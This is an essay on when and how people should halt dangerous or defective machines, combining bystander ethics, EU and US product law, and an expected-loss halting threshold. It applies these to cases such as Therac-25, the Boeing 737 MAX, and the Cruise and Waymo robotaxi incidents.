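Bystanders usually have a much weaker duty to act than the people who made the machine or decided to run it. They may not understand what they are seeing, and they seldom know what would replace the machine. But in an emergency, a bystander may be the only person close enough to stop the machine.

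Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. The steps caught his clothing, and his shirt tightened around his throat. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that surveillance video shows people passing him for more than twenty minutes. Two of them tugged at him for a moment before walking away. Nobody called for help until he had been trapped for about twenty minutes. A marked stop button was beside them, but nobody pressed it. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

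McCluskey was using the escalator, so he was not a third party in the way that a hospital visitor is. The reason to press the button also did not depend on a defect, since it would have been the same if every part of the escalator was working as designed. The case is important because so little was required of anyone. Perez points out that the danger is plain even to a non-expert and that nobody needs permission to press the button. Stopping an escalator can throw other riders off balance. That risk is a good reason not to press the button needlessly, but it carries little weight when a man is choking.

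It's therefore hard to defend the view that the passers-by had no duty because they would only have been allowing harm. The difference between doing and allowing matters most when helping demands a lot of the helper, and pressing a button takes almost no effort. Whether they deserve blame is a separate question, to which Franssen's distinction between having a reason and being justified applies. Anyone who walked past had a reason to press the button, but some may not have understood what was happening, and others may not have noticed the button. Two people were willing to pull at him, which suggests that indifference isn't the whole explanation.

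The law requires less of bystanders than morality does. Under section 37 of the same *Restatement*, a person whose conduct has not created a risk generally has no duty of care towards those in danger, with exceptions such as the one in section 39. So an American court could hold the farmer liable for leaving his mower running, but would be unlikely to hold the hiker liable for walking on.

A bystander has a narrower duty than an owner. If a visitor sees a hospital robot pin someone against a wall, she should press its stop button if she can reach it. If it only brushes past her, she should tell a porter. It isn't her place to decide whether the hospital should withdraw its robots, because she doesn't know whether a ward is waiting for insulin or whether the porters have trolleys to use instead.

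### How the law divides the reasons

Lawmakers have often had to distinguish machines that don't do their job from machines that endanger people. Their distinction roughly matches the one between function-based and moral reasons, though they didn't draw it for philosophical purposes.

In the United States, a vehicle maker must notify owners and offer a remedy, normally free of charge, when a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees recalls, gives examples such as steering parts that break suddenly, accelerators that stick, and wheels that crack. Its examples of problems that don't qualify include air conditioners and radios that don't work properly, poor paint, rust on nonstructural body panels, and excessive oil consumption.

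The driver with the broken air conditioner has a good function-based reason to complain to the dealer, but his discomfort doesn't make a pedestrian worse off unless, say, the heat makes him drowsy. NHTSA's list also includes ordinary wear of parts that owners are expected to inspect and replace, such as brake pads. Worn brake pads can kill someone, but they are not grounds for a recall because the danger comes from the owner's failure to maintain the car, not from something the maker did wrong. The rule therefore divides duties between makers and owners as well as classifying risks.

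The statute's word "unreasonable" doesn't settle the disagreements about risk. Someone who thinks only of expected harm will want to know how many people the defect is likely to kill and what the recall would cost, while someone who starts from rights will ask why other road users should bear the risk at all.

European Union law separates the reasons by giving different people different claims. Directive 2019/771 covers goods that traders sell to consumers. If the goods don't conform to the contract, the buyer can demand repair or replacement and, in some circumstances, a price reduction or refund. Conformity includes being suitable for normal purposes and having the qualities a buyer can reasonably expect, which can depend partly on the maker's advertising. This is fairly close to Franssen's view that a maker's predictions work like a promise, except that the buyer enforces it against the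 seller. A buyer could use this directive if her household robot's arm is too slow.

Directive 2024/2853 concerns products that injure people. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. Under the new directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The preamble says that defectiveness doesn't depend on fitness for use. The injured person can claim compensation whether or not she bought the product. If a defect makes the household robot run over a neighbour's foot, the neighbour can claim against the maker for the injury, but not for the robot's slow arm.

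Under the new directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one is already on the market or appears later. If one company invents a sensor that misses half as many people, other robots don't immediately become defective. The standard is what people are entitled to expect, which may well rise once the better sensor becomes common.

The two directives can apply to the same fault. A buyer can reasonably expect a household robot not to run people over, so a robot that does is unsafe and probably also fails to conform to the contract. The buyer can return it and get her money back, and a neighbour whose foot it breaks can claim compensation. But until somebody is hurt, the neighbour has no claim under either directive, and a buyer who is content with the robot and keeps using it has no reason to complain to the seller.

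## How strong the evidence of a defect must be to halt a machine

People often have to decide whether to stop a machine before they know whether it is defective. They may have only a warning light, an odd noise or one bad test result, any of which could be a false alarm. Perez calls the evidence that justifies a stop its "epistemic trigger". He points out that people can fail to press an escalator's stop button when they should, as at Davis station, or press it without cause and injure riders. Unless the evidence improves, making one mistake less common usually makes the other more common.

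### The rule

Suppose the hospital's delivery robot tests itself before each shift and reports a possible fault. The hospital can send it out anyway or halt it for an inspection. Assume for now that an inspection finds and corrects any fault. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, given the report. Let *L* be the loss from running a faulty robot for a shift, and *C* the loss from halting a sound one.

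If the hospital runs the robot, its expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it halts the robot, its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*, because halting is a mistake only when nothing is wrong. Halting is therefore better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

halt when *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

Both costs measure how much worse a mistake is than the right choice. Halting a faulty robot is the right choice but takes the same inspection, so *L* is only the harm beyond the cost of halting. If the inspection is instead counted whether or not there is a fault, and *H* is the whole harm from running a faulty robot, the rule is to halt when *p* exceeds *C* ÷ *H*. This is the same threshold, since *H* = *C* + *L*.

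The threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *C*. If *L* is nine times *C*, the threshold is 10%, and if they are equal, it is 50%. A manager's threshold therefore implies a ratio. If she won't halt the robot until a fault is more likely than not, she is treating a wasted inspection as at least as bad as a shift with a faulty robot, even if she means only to be careful about evidence.

The rule's most important assumption is that halting the robot removes the danger, which is false when stopping is itself dangerous. The rule also assumes that the hospital has only two options, although it could slow the robot down or test it again. *L* is an average, since a robot with a faulty sensor will usually get through a shift without hitting anyone, and like any expected harm, it leaves out who gets hurt. The rule also puts *L* and *C* on a single scale, which is harmless when the hospital bears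 both, but much less so when one of them is a visitor's broken ankle.

### One alarm or two

Suppose the robot's arm and its obstacle sensor each have a fault in one shift in 1,000. Each has a self-test that catches 95% of faults but gives a false alarm in 1% of fault-free shifts. In 100,000 shifts, each part will be faulty in 100, and its test will catch 95 of those faults. In the other 99,900 shifts, the test will give 999 false alarms. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are therefore real, so after a single alarm the probability of a fault is about 8.7%. It is this low, even with a good test, because faults are so rare.

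Whether an 8.7% chance of a defect is enough to halt the robot depends on the part. If a shift of late deliveries from a slow arm is five times as bad as a wasted inspection, the threshold for halting is 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%, so the hospital should send the robot out. Running it has an expected loss of 0.43*C*, against 0.91*C* for halting it, where *C* is the loss from a wasted inspection. If a shift with a faulty sensor is a hundred times as bad as a wasted inspection, the threshold is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. Running the robot then has an expected loss of 8.7*C*, so the hospital should halt it. The hospital can therefore consistently ignore one alarm from the arm and act on one from the sensor.

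A second alarm changes the decision about the arm. If the two tests are independent, about 90 of the 95 faulty arms will set off the alarm again, but only about ten of the 999 sound ones will. An arm that sets off the alarm twice is therefore about 90% likely to be faulty.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose half of the false alarms have a lasting cause, such as a smear on the test's own camera. Those alarms will recur on every test, so two alarms in a row make a fault only about 15% likely, still below the arm's threshold. A technician who repeats a test should therefore use a different instrument if possible, or at least clean the lens.

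The simple rule also leaves out the option of testing again, which is often the best one. A second independent test can reduce the hospital's expected loss on the arm from 0.43*C* to about 0.03*C*, so it is worth running if it costs less than about two-fifths as much as a wasted inspection.

Evidence can also build up gradually, as when a sensor's readings drift from one shift to the next. In the early 1960s, the Soviet mathematician Albert Shiryaev studied a problem of this kind, known as quickest detection. A fault begins at some unknown moment, and an observer who sees only noisy readings wants to halt the machine soon after that moment but not before it. There is a penalty for each false alarm and for each unit of delay once the fault has begun. Shiryaev showed that, under standard assumptions about when faults begin and how the readings vary, the best policy is to use each reading to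 update the probability that the fault has already begun, and to halt the first time this probability reaches a fixed threshold. The policy has the same form as the simple rule, but its threshold also depends on how often faults begin and how much another reading would reveal, so it generally differs from *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*).

### Whose costs count

The hospital can decide how large both losses are for the arm, at least as far as its function-based reason goes. If it stops caring what time the linen arrives, *L* falls to zero, the threshold rises to 100%, and no evidence of a slow arm is enough to justify an inspection. It can't lower *L* this way for the sensor, because the sensor's *L* consists mostly of injuries to visitors.

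The moral question is how much of *C* the hospital may weigh against a visitor's safety. *C* includes a technician's time, some money and a manager's irritation. On some views of risk, the visitor can object that these costs shouldn't count in full because she gains nothing when the hospital avoids them. If only a fifth of *C* may count, the threshold for the sensor falls from about 1% to 0.2 ÷ 100.2, or about 0.2%.

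| Evidence | Probability of a fault | Arm (threshold 17%) | Sensor, all of *C* counts (1%) | Sensor, a fifth of *C* counts (0.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 0.1% | Run | Run | Run |
| One alarm | 8.7% | Run | Halt | Halt |
| One alarm, then a clear independent test | 0.5% | Run | Run | Halt |
| Two independent alarms | 90% | Halt | Halt | Halt |

The restriction changes the decision only in the third row. A clear second test makes a fault less likely, but still about five times as likely as it was before the first alarm. If the hospital may count its own costs in full, it can send the robot out. Otherwise it has to pay for an inspection that will find nothing wrong about 199 times out of 200.

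There is a good case for some restriction, because money can make up for a wasted inspection but not for a lost leg. The manager's estimates of *p*, *L* and *C* are also likely to lean towards running the robot, since the cost of halting it comes out of her budget this week, while the injury will probably never happen. Counting her own costs at less than face value is a crude way to correct for this.

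Critics will object that the same reasoning would forbid ordinary useful machines. If less than a tenth of *C* may count, the threshold for the sensor falls below 0.1%, the chance before testing that it is faulty in any given shift. The hospital would then have to halt the robot whenever it had no test result, even if nobody had noticed anything wrong. If none of *C* may count, the threshold is zero and the robot could never run, because about one robot in 20,000 has a faulty sensor even after a clear test.

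That objection defeats a complete ban on counting the operator's costs, but not a discount. But nobody has a principled way to choose the size of the discount. Counting *C* at a fifth gives the same thresholds as counting the injuries five times. A hospital that discounts *C* after giving full weight to the injuries, including the fact that visitors never agreed to the risk, may therefore be counting the same consideration twice.

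Discounting the part of *C* that is the operator's own convenience and profit is defensible, mainly as a guard against wishful estimates. There is no similar case for discounting the harm to patients whose medicine arrives late, since the hospital has obligations to them too. If that harm makes up four-fifths of *C*, it should count in full, and discounting only the rest lowers the threshold from about 1% to about 0.8%.

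### Deciding in advance

An airliner has so many parts that grounding it for every fault, even one as minor as a broken reading light, would often strand passengers. Regulators therefore allow an airline to keep a minimum equipment list (MEL), which states which items may be out of order during a flight and on what conditions. Because the list is written in advance, it keeps an impatient manager from setting the threshold.

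In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves minimum equipment lists. According to the FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), an aircraft may not take off with an inoperative item related to airworthiness unless that item is on the list. The aircraft stays grounded even if nobody has shown that the fault is dangerous, because anyone who wants to fly with it must have shown beforehand that it is safe enough. "Inoperative" includes items that don't consistently work within their approved limits. A landing light that comes on most evenings is therefore inoperative, and the crew can't argue that it will probably work tonight.

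A minimum equipment list typically sets conditions for flying with a fault. An aircraft with broken de-icing equipment may fly where there is no ice, and one without a landing light may fly by day. AviationPros' *Minimum Equipment Lists* gives the example of an aircraft whose cabin pressurisation has failed. It can fly safely if it stays at or below a pressure altitude of 10,000 feet, or if the people on board have extra oxygen.

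In these cases the fault is certain (*p* is 100%), so the halting rule depends only on whether the whole harm from flying, *H*, is greater than the loss from not flying. The conditions lower *H* by keeping the aircraft out of situations where the missing equipment would matter. A hospital could do the same by running a robot with a doubtful sensor only in a locked service corridor.

The airline must also repair each item by a deadline. Depending on the item's category, this is three, ten or 120 days, not counting the day of discovery, or some other period that the list specifies. If a fault adds the same small risk every day, 120 days of flying add forty times as much risk as three. A deadline keeps a risk that is tolerable for a few days from continuing indefinitely.

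Because experts draw up the list before any particular fault occurs, they make the decision without a full aircraft waiting at the gate. Each airline bases its list on a master list for the type of aircraft, and may be stricter but never more lenient. Such a list seems to protect better against self-serving estimates than asking a manager to discount her own costs by some fraction. But it is of little use against a design flaw, because it deals only with items that have stopped working, and dangerous software may be doing exactly what its designers specified.

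### An alarm with a single key

The makers of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with radiation, sorted faults in advance. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six people massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes two ways in which it stopped when it detected a fault. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a "treatment pause", the operator could continue with the same settings by pressing a single key, P for "proceed", up to five times before the machine required a reset.

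The machine often paused. A therapist at one clinic reported about forty dose-rate faults on some days, and they usually did the patient no harm. Many of the error messages contained only the word "malfunction" and a number.

In July 1985, a woman in Hamilton, Ontario, was being treated for cervical cancer when the radiation machine paused after five seconds and displayed that it had given no dose. The operator pressed P to continue, as operators there normally did. The machine paused four more times, then would not continue without a reset. A hospital technician found nothing wrong with it. The maker later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, when a normal treatment was about 200. She died of her cancer that November, but the radiation had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed a replacement had she lived.

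The operator who ignored five alarms is less to blame than she may seem, because each alarm was only weak evidence of an overdose. Suppose one pause in 10,000 accompanied an overdose. Pressing P would then be safe 9,999 times out of 10,000, and operators would see this every day. Several pauses in one treatment were stronger evidence than the same number spread over a morning. But the display also kept showing that the patient had received nothing, and it was not an independent check because it relied on the machine's own measurement of the dose.

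Even so, the halting rule would have required her to stop. If an unnecessary check takes an hour and an overdose shortens a patient's life by twenty years, *L* is about 175,000 times *C*, so the threshold is about one in 175,000, far below one in 10,000.

But a clinic couldn't have followed this rule on a day with forty pauses, because forty one-hour checks don't fit into a day. It would have treated almost nobody, and some of its patients would have died of untreated cancer. The rule fails here because it considers each alarm separately and counts only the hour lost to that check, when halting at every alarm would leave the clinic without a usable machine. The clinic would then have to choose between withdrawing the machine and ignoring the alarms, and either choice would defeat the purpose of having alarms.

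A better detector would have removed much of the problem. If the machine had distinguished a low dose rate from a failure that could injure someone, operators could have cleared the first by pressing a key and treated the second as an emergency. Only the maker could have provided this, and its engineers seem to have thought it unnecessary. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a university course page, the first safety analysis left out the software, even though the machine relied on it for nearly all of its safety. When problems began, investigators assumed that the hardware was at fault and examined only that, and if people give a defect zero probability, no amount of evidence will persuade them to halt the machine because of it.

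Nobody can calculate the actual odds that the operators faced. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was no official investigation of the accidents and that only partial information is available about how the maker developed the software. The one-in-10,000 figure could be ten times too high or too low without changing what the rule implies for a single pause.

### Fifteen predicted crashes

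On 29 October 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The sensor was faulty, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

Eight days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond, and it decided that Boeing would have to change the design. In December, its engineers estimated that even with the directive in force, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during its life if nobody corrected MCAS, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a life of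 thirty years. The FAA expected Boeing to have a correction by July 2019 and let the aircraft fly in the meantime.

On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, call the FAA's decision a gamble with the public's safety. The phrase is fair, but the second crash doesn't by itself show that the gamble was a bad one. That depends on what the FAA knew, or should have found out, in December.

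The figure of 15 crashes is also a poor guide to that decision because it covers thirty years, and the FAA was deciding whether to leave MCAS alone for roughly seven months. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the exact estimates as 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths, or about 190 deaths per crash. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for the full thirty years, that would be one crash for every 9,400 aircraft-years of service. By March, the fleet had 387 aircraft, which would complete about 226 aircraft-years in seven months. The chance of another crash before July was therefore roughly 2.4% on the FAA's own numbers, with between four and five expected deaths.

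Since the defect was known, the question was whether those deaths outweighed the cost of parking the fleet. At ten million dollars per death, they come to about 46 million dollars, or some 560 dollars a day for each aircraft. An airline surely loses far more than that by parking a new jet. Even if only a fifth of the airlines' losses may count, grounding is justified only up to about 2,800 dollars a day. On these figures, then, a regulator who followed the halting rule could have let the aircraft fly. (This leaves out the value of the aircraft itself, which wouldn't change the picture much.)

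But the figures were unreliable. The engineers had assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. If the true figure was one in ten, and the estimate rises in proportion, the chance of a crash before July was nearer one in four. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer who worked on other estimates of this kind, told The Columbian that the method takes something qualitative "and makes it look quantitative". He said he had once asked several FAA pilots for the same number, received hugely varying answers, and settled on one in 100 as reasonable.

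In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, rather than the four that FAA guidance assumed, and described the result as catastrophic. This was evidence that the assumption was too optimistic, though weak evidence, because it came from one pilot in one session. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that Boeing had passed it on to the FAA.

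The FAA could have made a simpler check with data it already had. The 737 MAX had been in service for 17 months when the Lion Air flight crashed, and about 240 aircraft were flying by then. If the fleet had grown steadily, its aircraft had completed a combined total of roughly 170 years of service, with one crash. The December estimate implied one crash in 9,400 years. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the estimate took the directive to pilots into account, and a rate based on a single crash is unreliable. But if the estimate was right, either the Lion Air crash was very bad luck or a reminder to pilots had made the aircraft about fifty times safer. At a rate of one crash in 170 years, the FAA should have expected more than one crash by July, and grounding would have been justified if it cost no more than about 30,000 dollars a day for each aircraft.

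When estimates differ this much, the regulator should not compare a single number with a threshold. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), which Congress ordered after the crashes, found that the FAA did not fully consider uncertainty when it compared its results with its risk thresholds, and recommended a written procedure for taking it into account. The study could not comment on the 737 MAX estimate because the FAA declined to discuss it, but its criticism of the general method applies to that case too.

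The FAA had a numerical threshold for action. The Columbian reports that a fleet risk above 0.02 requires the agency to issue at least a directive, and that the 737 MAX's estimated risk was 770 times that figure. The newspaper presents the directive as a response to the estimate, but the FAA's administrator told Congress that the directive came first. If he was right, the agency had already taken the only step the threshold required when it made the estimate.

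There was also no deadline for the correction. In November 2018, a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that it might take "maybe six weeks-ish". Twenty-two months later, the aircraft was still grounded. An aircraft can't take off if its airline leaves a broken landing light for too long, but nothing comparable would have stopped the 737 MAX in July if the correction was late. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAXs between the two crashes, and each one added to the risk.

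Grounding the planes would have cost the airlines and Boeing money, while flying them endangered crews and passengers, who knew little or nothing about the estimate. The FAA also assumed that crashes would kill five people on the ground, who had not bought a ticket, for every 100 on board. Deaths on the ground make up about 139 of the 2,921 predicted.

After the second crash, the FAA asked for even stronger evidence. On 12 March 2019, its acting head said that its review had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The agency changed its position the next day, after Boeing showed officials that the two flights had followed similar paths and that a part from the Ethiopian wreck was in the position in which MCAS could activate. This was good evidence of a common cause. But waiting until a common cause is more likely than not makes sense only if grounding a sound fleet is at least as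 bad as flying a defective one. By the evening of 12 March, China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the aircraft without Boeing's evidence.

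## When stopping the machine is itself dangerous

When a regulator grounds an airliner, it forbids further take-offs but doesn't tell pilots already in the air to switch off their engines. An aircraft can stand idle on the ground for months without hurting anybody, but in flight it has to keep working until it lands, whatever is wrong with it.

The simple halting rule assumes that a halted machine is harmless, but many are not. A halt can hurt people who depend on the machine's work or need to get past it.

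### Safe states

A halted machine is in a safe state when it endangers people no more than it must. A circular saw reaches this state when its blade stops turning. Cutting the power may not be the best way to stop the blade, because it can keep spinning for a while without power, whereas a powered motor can brake it. Perez notes that the international standard for machinery distinguishes an immediate power cut from a controlled stop, which removes power only after the machine has stopped. Washington's transit authority similarly used a "glide stop" for ordinary escalator halts, which slowed the steps to a standstill within 60 inches so that riders didn't pitch forward.

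A chemical plant takes a long time to stop. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so suddenly cutting the power may cause a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order. Even when a court halts work because of an imminent danger, American law allows the work to cease "in a safe and orderly manner".

An aircraft in flight has no safe state until it has landed. After a fault, the closest it can come to stopping is to land at the nearest suitable airport, which requires most of the aircraft to keep working for perhaps another hour. Engineers call a machine fail-safe if it becomes safe by stopping after a fault, and fail-operational if it can keep working. Designers of fail-operational machines duplicate the most important parts so that if one fails, another can take over.

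Like the saw, the hospital's delivery robot is usually safe once it stops. But if it stops across the doors of an operating theatre while porters are bringing in a bleeding patient, it endangers the patient. The hospital therefore has to define the robot's safe state as something like "stationary, against a wall and clear of any door", not just "stationary". A robot with a faulty obstacle sensor may be unable to reach such a position without running into somebody.

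### Moral reasons on both sides

If a hospital halts all its robots, a patient may go without her insulin. Even if the hospital would only be allowing this harm by withdrawing the robots' help, rather than causing it, it owes its patients their medicine however it delivers it.

The patient outside the theatre has a different complaint, because the hospital has put an obstacle in her way. On any plausible view, that is doing harm, even if she never relied on the robot.

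There are moral reasons both for and against halting the robot. "Safety first" doesn't settle the matter, because halting the robot and leaving it running can both endanger people.

### A car that moved again

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who had stopped in a crosswalk, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses an investigation commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct what happened next. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped in less than two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again with her trapped underneath, dragging her some 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. It stopped because her body had made a wheel slip and the software detected that something was wrong with the car's motion. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

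Cruise had designed this manoeuvre to make people safer. A car standing in a traffic lane is a hazard to others, so after many kinds of collision the software made the car pull over. The industry calls the intended result a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the one with the least risk. The woman under the car would have been far safer if it had stayed where it first stopped.

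The investigators identified no hardware or software failure. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and responded accordingly. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with the American vehicle safety regulator, covers 950 copies of the software and estimates that 100% of them had the defect, so this was a design flaw. According to the company, a car with the corrected software would have stayed where it was.

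Koopman thinks that a car should wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, even if it holds up traffic. The case for this is strong, because a ten-second wait usually delays other drivers very little and the car can still be moved afterwards, while moving a car with someone under it does irreversible harm. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already dragging the pedestrian. The rule would need exceptions, such as for a car that has stopped on a railway crossing.

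He also suggests that Cruise's engineers may have chosen otherwise because the company had been severely criticised earlier that year for stranded cars blocking streets. If so, they were responding to a real danger, but they let the car move before anyone could find out whether moving was safe.

Halting the rest of the fleet was much easier. A parked taxi in a depot endangers nobody, and its passengers can take another taxi. Even so, Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road for about three weeks while it investigated. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and the company paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. Its report attributes the length of the review partly to the rarity of the circumstances. Rarity affects how much harm to expect in three weeks, but the burden of parking the cars fell mainly on Cruise, so it needed much less evidence to halt them than it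 would need to stop a machine on which people's lives depended.

### Cars that stayed where they were

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the area went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits at the junction for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but at about five in the afternoon requests rose well above their usual level and the answers slowed down.

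Long delays can build up when requests arrive even slightly faster than remote staff can answer them. If staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 22, then after an hour 120 requests are waiting, and the next one will wait about six minutes. These figures are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has relative to its fleet.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo adds that the total includes some stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

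SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 times that people had to retrieve a car manually. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but seems to confuse stops with cars. More seriously, it found that at least three cars hindered the emergency services. Together they delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was keeping a fire truck from an active fire. Waymo suspended its service about nine minutes later.

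It is sensible for one car to wait at a junction where the traffic lights are out, because it might otherwise hit a cyclist. But hundreds of cars doing this in the same few square miles obstruct people who have nothing to do with Waymo, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance. The failed lights were not a defect in the cars, but an operator who halted a defective fleet by making every car stop at once would cause the same obstruction.

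*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so the cars needn't ask for help at each dark light. This should keep the streets clearer, but it also removes a human check. To judge whether the change is worthwhile, the city would need to know how often remote workers' answers had prevented mistakes, which the number of dark signals crossed doesn't show.

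Whether a car in doubt should stay still or clear the road depends on whether it has evidence that someone may be underneath it. A car that has just hit something, as in the Cruise case, has that evidence and should stay still. Without such evidence, a car at a dark traffic light, as in the Waymo case, should move to the kerb if nobody answers within a minute and it can see a clear way there.

### When the fault makes the halt riskier

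Operators can stop a nuclear reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and producing heat, which pumps must carry away. If a fault affects those pumps, the operators have a reason to shut the reactor down, because they may need the pumps in an emergency. They also have a reason to keep it running, because a shutdown would make them rely on the impaired pumps immediately.

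Suppose that each day of running a reactor with a faulty pump adds one in a million to the chance of a serious accident, that shutting it down and restarting it adds five in a million in total, and that the risk while it is shut down is otherwise negligible. The two options are equally risky if the repair takes five days. The operators should therefore keep the reactor running if the repair takes three days, but shut it down if the repair takes two weeks.

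Operators can keep a defective reactor running too long when the engineers don't know how long the repair will take. Suppose the engineers say the repair needs two more days, and two days later they say the same thing again. Each time, the operators keep the reactor running because two more days would add a risk of two in a million, while a shutdown would add five in a million. After ten such extensions they have accepted an added risk of 20 in a million, four times that of shutting down on the first day. Each decision was reasonable given the estimate, but the operators should have stopped believing the estimate. Setting a deadline before the repair begins would protect them from this, much as repair deadlines do for an aircraft with a broken landing light.

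People near the reactor are at risk whether the operators shut it down or keep it running. They can reasonably ask for the course that endangers them least, even when a shutdown would look more cautious. They also have reason to distrust an operator who always finds that the safest course is to keep selling electricity, so someone other than the operator should check the figures.

### A faulty device in the user's own body

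An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heart and gives it a shock if the rhythm becomes dangerous. If a model turns out to be defective, a surgeon can replace the device, but the operation can cause an infection or other complications. Switching the device off leaves the patient without protection.

Suppose that one in 100 devices of a certain model will fail to give a shock, and that a patient who needs a shock and doesn't get one will die. Suppose also that the replacement operation kills one patient in 200. A woman with a 20% chance of ever needing a shock has a 0.2% chance of dying because of the defect (1% of 20%). The operation carries a 0.5% risk, so she should keep the device. Another patient is almost certain to need a shock. His risk from the defect is close to 1%, so he should have the operation. (Real decisions are more complicated, since some patients are also likely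 to need a new battery soon, which requires an operation anyway.)

The defect is the same in both patients, and their reasons are prudential because the user of the machine is also the only person it endangers. The woman may therefore choose the operation over living with the worry, even if the figures slightly favor not operating. The hospital doesn't have this freedom with its robot, because it can't decide on a visitor's behalf that she would rather run the risk of a broken ankle.

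The maker and the doctor still have a moral duty to tell a patient who already has the defective implant about the risks of keeping it and of having surgery to replace it, since she can't make a prudent choice without an honest account of both. The maker also has a conclusive reason to stop supplying the defective model if a sound one is available. A new patient needs an operation in any case, so giving him the sound device adds no surgical risk.

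### Between running and off

That last policy halts new uses and leaves existing ones alone. It often works for machines that are hard to stop halfway. A hospital that suspects a fault in its robots can let them finish their current trips and assign no new ones. Some power failures in San Francisco were apparent from noon, five hours before the requests for help became a problem. If Waymo had stopped accepting passengers in the area at two o'clock, fewer cars would probably have been at dark junctions at five. This is easy to say afterwards, since the cars were working well in the first few hours, but turning away passengers for an afternoon would have done little harm.

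Another option is to slow the machine down. At half its usual speed, the robot has a quarter of the kinetic energy, so a collision does less damage, and someone it fails to detect has twice as long to step aside. Deliveries take longer, though, which may be a reason to slow only the robots whose sensors are in doubt. The hospital can also confine them to a locked corridor. These measures help only if they reduce the danger in question. Slowing down a surgical robot that may cut in the wrong place, for example, doesn't make it safe.

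A human can take over if one is available in time. Cruise's remote staff responded quickly, but the car acted before they could step in. Waymo's cars waited for help, but too many of them needed it at once. Koopman argues that a safety driver inside the Cruise car could have prevented the dragging, and that such drivers would probably have prevented or eased many of the earlier strandings. After the crash, Cruise kept its supervised test cars running with corrected software while its driverless cars stood idle.

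When many machines have to stop, the order can matter. Waymo told its cars to pull over and then returned them to its depots in waves. An article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody might have to move particular cars first. This may be difficult for remote workers who treat each car as a separate problem.

### What to settle before the machine is in use

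Most of these options have to be prepared in advance. A company can't hire safety drivers during a power cut, and hospital porters can't use manual trolleys that the hospital doesn't have. Before putting a machine into service, its operator should therefore know what its safe state is in each place where it might have to stop, and how it will reach that state if the part it needs to do so has failed.

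It should also be clear who may order a shutdown. Under American federal rules, Perez reports, qualified operators carry out an emergency shutdown at a chemical plant, while a worker who notices the danger may only refuse to work in it. California went further for its refineries after a 2012 fire at one in Richmond, letting any employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. This division seems good when an abrupt stop can cause an explosion, because the person who first smells gas may not know which valve to close, but shouldn't have to persuade managers before someone who does know can act.

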